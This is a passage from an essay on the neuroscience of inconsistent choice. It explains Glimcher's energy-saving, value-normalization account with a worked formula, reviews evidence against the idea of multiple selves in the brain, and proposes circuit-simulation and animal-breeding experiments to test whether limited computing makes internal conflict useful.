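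The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that such choices result from the brain saving energy. A person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, and the brain uses 400 of them. If a brain ten times as precise needed ten times the energy, the person would have to eat 5,600 kilocalories a day, nearly three times as much. Occasionally picking the second-best snack may be better than needing that much more food.

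Glimcher thinks the brain saves energy by representing each option's value relative to the others. If $V_i$ is the value of option *i*, the neurons that represent it fire at a rate of roughly

$$R_i = \frac{V_i^{\alpha}}{M + \sum_j w_j V_j^{\alpha}}$$

where *M* reflects the values that the person has come to expect, $w_j$ is the weight of each option and *α* sets the shape of the response. Take *α* and the weights as 1 and *M* as 10. Two options worth 10 and 9 produce signals of 0.345 and 0.310. If we add a third option worth 8, the signals for the first two fall to 0.270 and 0.243. The gap between them shrinks by about a fifth, so random variation in firing will more often make the person pick the wrong one.

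Some experiments fit this account. After hungry people had spent a while bidding only on snacks they didn't much like, they bid about 10% more for snacks in general. The effect wore off as they saw the full range again. The evidence on how adding a third option affects choices is more mixed.

Glimcher also disputes the evidence for several selves. In one brain-imaging study, two areas responded to immediate rewards but not to delayed ones, as if they belonged to an impulsive self. When other researchers made the delayed rewards larger, the same areas responded to those too. Three reviews, together covering hundreds of studies, also supported a single signal for value.

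This counts more against selves that take turns than against parts that compete to influence a shared total. Dulberg and colleagues' divided learner added up the values from its four networks before it acted, so a scanner that picked up only the total would also have found a single value signal. Still, Glimcher's account explains inconsistent choices with a resource limit and no conflict. Unlike Livnat and Pippenger's account of systematic mistakes, it predicts errors that depend on the other options available and what the person has recently seen.

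### The missing experiment

No known experiment has tested the 2006 result directly. The studies of mice compare needs within one kind of brain. A direct test would have to compare brains with different computing limits and show that each was about as good as its limit allowed.

*Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025) offers a template for part of this work. The researchers gave people a task simple enough that they could predict how optimal, bounded-optimal and suboptimal strategies would perform it. They compared these predictions with people's behaviour, then ran further experiments to find out which mental limits led people to use the strategies they did.

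Researchers could begin testing the 2006 result with simulated circuits. They would choose a small task and a fixed rule for identifying agents, then find the best circuit with conflict and the best without it for each limit on the number of gates. If limited computing power makes conflict useful, the circuits without conflict should perform worse than the others at some limits and match them at higher ones. If they never performed worse on any of a wide range of tasks, the theorem would still be true but would matter little in practice.

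Researchers could breed some lines of animals for larger brains and others for smaller ones, while keeping the task the same for many generations. They could then weaken one part of the brain and see whether the others adjusted for the good of the whole animal. If opposed objectives became rarer as brains grew, that would support the idea that limited computing power causes the conflict. If the conflict stayed the same, it might be a leftover from earlier brains, or it might persist because it did no harm. Fruit flies would suit this experiment better than mice because they breed faster. Conflict between genes from the two parents would also be a less likely explanation for the result, since the best evidence for imprinted genes comes from mammals and flowering plants.
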